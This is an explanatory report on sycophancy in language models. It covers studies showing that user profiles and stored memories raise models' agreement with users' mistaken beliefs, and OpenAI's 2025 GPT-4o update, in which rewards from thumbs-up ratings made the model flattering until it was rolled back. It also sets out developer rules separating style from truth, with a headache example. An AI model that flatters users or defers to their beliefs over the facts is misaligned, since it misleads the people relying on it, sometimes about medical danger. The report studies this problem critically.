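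The instructions for warmth in this experiment asked the models to act like the user's closest friend, reassuring users and validating their feelings. Validating a feeling is close to validating the belief behind it, and the experiment can't show whether kindness without reassurance would reduce accuracy as much. The models are also fairly old, and a developer who trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the trade-off. But developers can't assume that a change of style won't affect accuracy. They should test every preset on the same factual questions, including questions from users who are upset or mistaken, because the problem didn't show up on the standard tests here.

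### Profiles, memory and agreement

A model given information about a user has more to agree with. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole chat history, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

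| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Estimated change with chat history | Estimated change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

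For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile's prompt was designed for personalisation, which may have contributed. Jain and colleagues shortened the Reddit posts and made them more general, so in some cases the remaining details may not have justified the original verdict. This could inflate the baseline rates, but it wouldn't explain why adding a profile raised them.

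In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular persona, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different persona made almost no difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the message. The increase fell to 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message.

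Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher figures in *PersistBench*. They tested 18 models on 200 combinations of stored memories and neutral questions. The median model failed about 98% of these tests by deferring to the user's stored beliefs, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. A model failed a test if any one of its three answers was sycophantic, but a 98% failure rate over three independent answers still implies that at least 72% of single answers fail. The selection of tests matters more than this scoring rule. The researchers used a search that kept the combinations most likely to make models fail, so the figures describe hard cases and not ordinary use.

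Together, these studies are good evidence that memory can cause sycophancy, though none shows how often it does so in everyday conversations. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a model can know about its user without becoming much more agreeable. Common tests may not reveal which models manage this. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that existing memory benchmarks mainly measure whether a system finds the right memory and tell us little about whether it uses that memory well.

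Personalisation can harm factual answers as well as advice. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that answer factual questions to match a user's earlier statements instead of the truth. In a simulation, learners played by a language model gained less accurate knowledge from a personalised model than from an ordinary one.

Hiding irrelevant memories from the model doesn't help much with sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model select which memories to pass on, the share of cases in which memories leaked into unrelated topics fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. This is probably because a user's belief about vaccines, for example, is relevant to a question about vaccines, so the filter keeps it. A stricter filter, based on similarity of wording and meaning, reduced sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but models then failed 97% of the tests in which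 they should have used a memory, up from 20%. A better approach is to let the model see relevant beliefs and train or instruct it not to treat them as facts. An automatically optimised prompt with such an instruction gave one of the best balances between avoiding sycophancy and using helpful memories.

### Two episodes at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second post in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept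 sycophancy in check. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The problem came from optimising for approval across millions of conversations, where small rewards for agreement can together change a model's personality. This can happen though each thumbs-up was probably a sincere response to one answer. Trials in which users chose the version they liked didn't reveal the problem, because they measured much the same thing as the ratings.

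In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the model list. Many users objected, some because they relied on GPT-4o for their work and others because they missed its manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. The company then made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that it was too formal, and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

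The complaints show that some users care a great deal about a model's manner, and that even a more capable new default can take away something they value. They don't show how many users felt this way, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to write in. They also don't separate a taste for warmth from a taste for agreement, which matters because GPT-4o was the model whose flattery OpenAI had tried to correct in April. If OpenAI's internal tests were sound, its change to GPT-5 is a small piece of evidence that a developer can add some warmth without adding flattery.

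### What developers let users change

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. In the late 2025 versions, each rule has a level of authority. Users and outside developers can't override the highest level, which includes limits on seriously harmful help. Most matters of style are guidelines, the lowest level, and a user can change them without saying so directly. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. But the Model Spec says the factual parts of an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with the user's phrasing. The model may express sympathy for a user's opinion but shouldn't adopt it just to agree.

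Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions. It lets users change some defaults. For example, they can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and they can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Its honesty standard is stricter than many people's and rules out even white lies.

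The two documents agree on most of the important points. Both let a user's preferences change how a model talks, but not what it presents as true. The documents describe what the companies intend, but the experiments on profiles and memory show that models don't always behave that way.

### Two users with the same symptom

Suppose two people each tell a model that they have a severe headache that reached its worst within a minute. One has asked for short, friendly answers, and the other for technical detail and no expressions of sympathy.

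| Feature | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three sentences | Several paragraphs, starting with the advice |
| Tone | Acknowledges that the pain must be frightening | Neutral |
| Technical depth | "Bleeding around the brain" | "Subarachnoid haemorrhage", with an explanation of the tests |
| Possible cause | A bleed, though many such headaches have less serious causes | The same |
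| What to do | Get emergency care now, even if the pain eases | The same |

The short answer has to omit some things, but it must keep the advice and the reason for it. A model trained with a reward for brevity alone might cut the words "even if the pain eases", which could be the most important ones for someone who starts to feel better. The common standard therefore has to require a minimum content as well as forbid false statements.

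Personal facts can justify different medical advice. If two people have mild headaches after a knock to the head and only one takes blood thinners, that person has a higher risk of bleeding and more reason to be examined urgently. A model that advises them differently is applying the same rule to different situations. A tester could check for this by swapping the users' style preferences, which should not change the advice, and then swapping their medical details, which should change it whenever the risk changes.

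Suppose the first user's stored profile also says that they distrust doctors and think their headaches come from stress. The model can use this to choose its words, perhaps by explaining what a scan could show that they can't learn by guessing. It should still recommend emergency care. If the user understands the danger and decides not to go, repeating the warning in every sentence probably won't help. But the model shouldn't start describing the headache as harmless just because the user has decided to believe it is.
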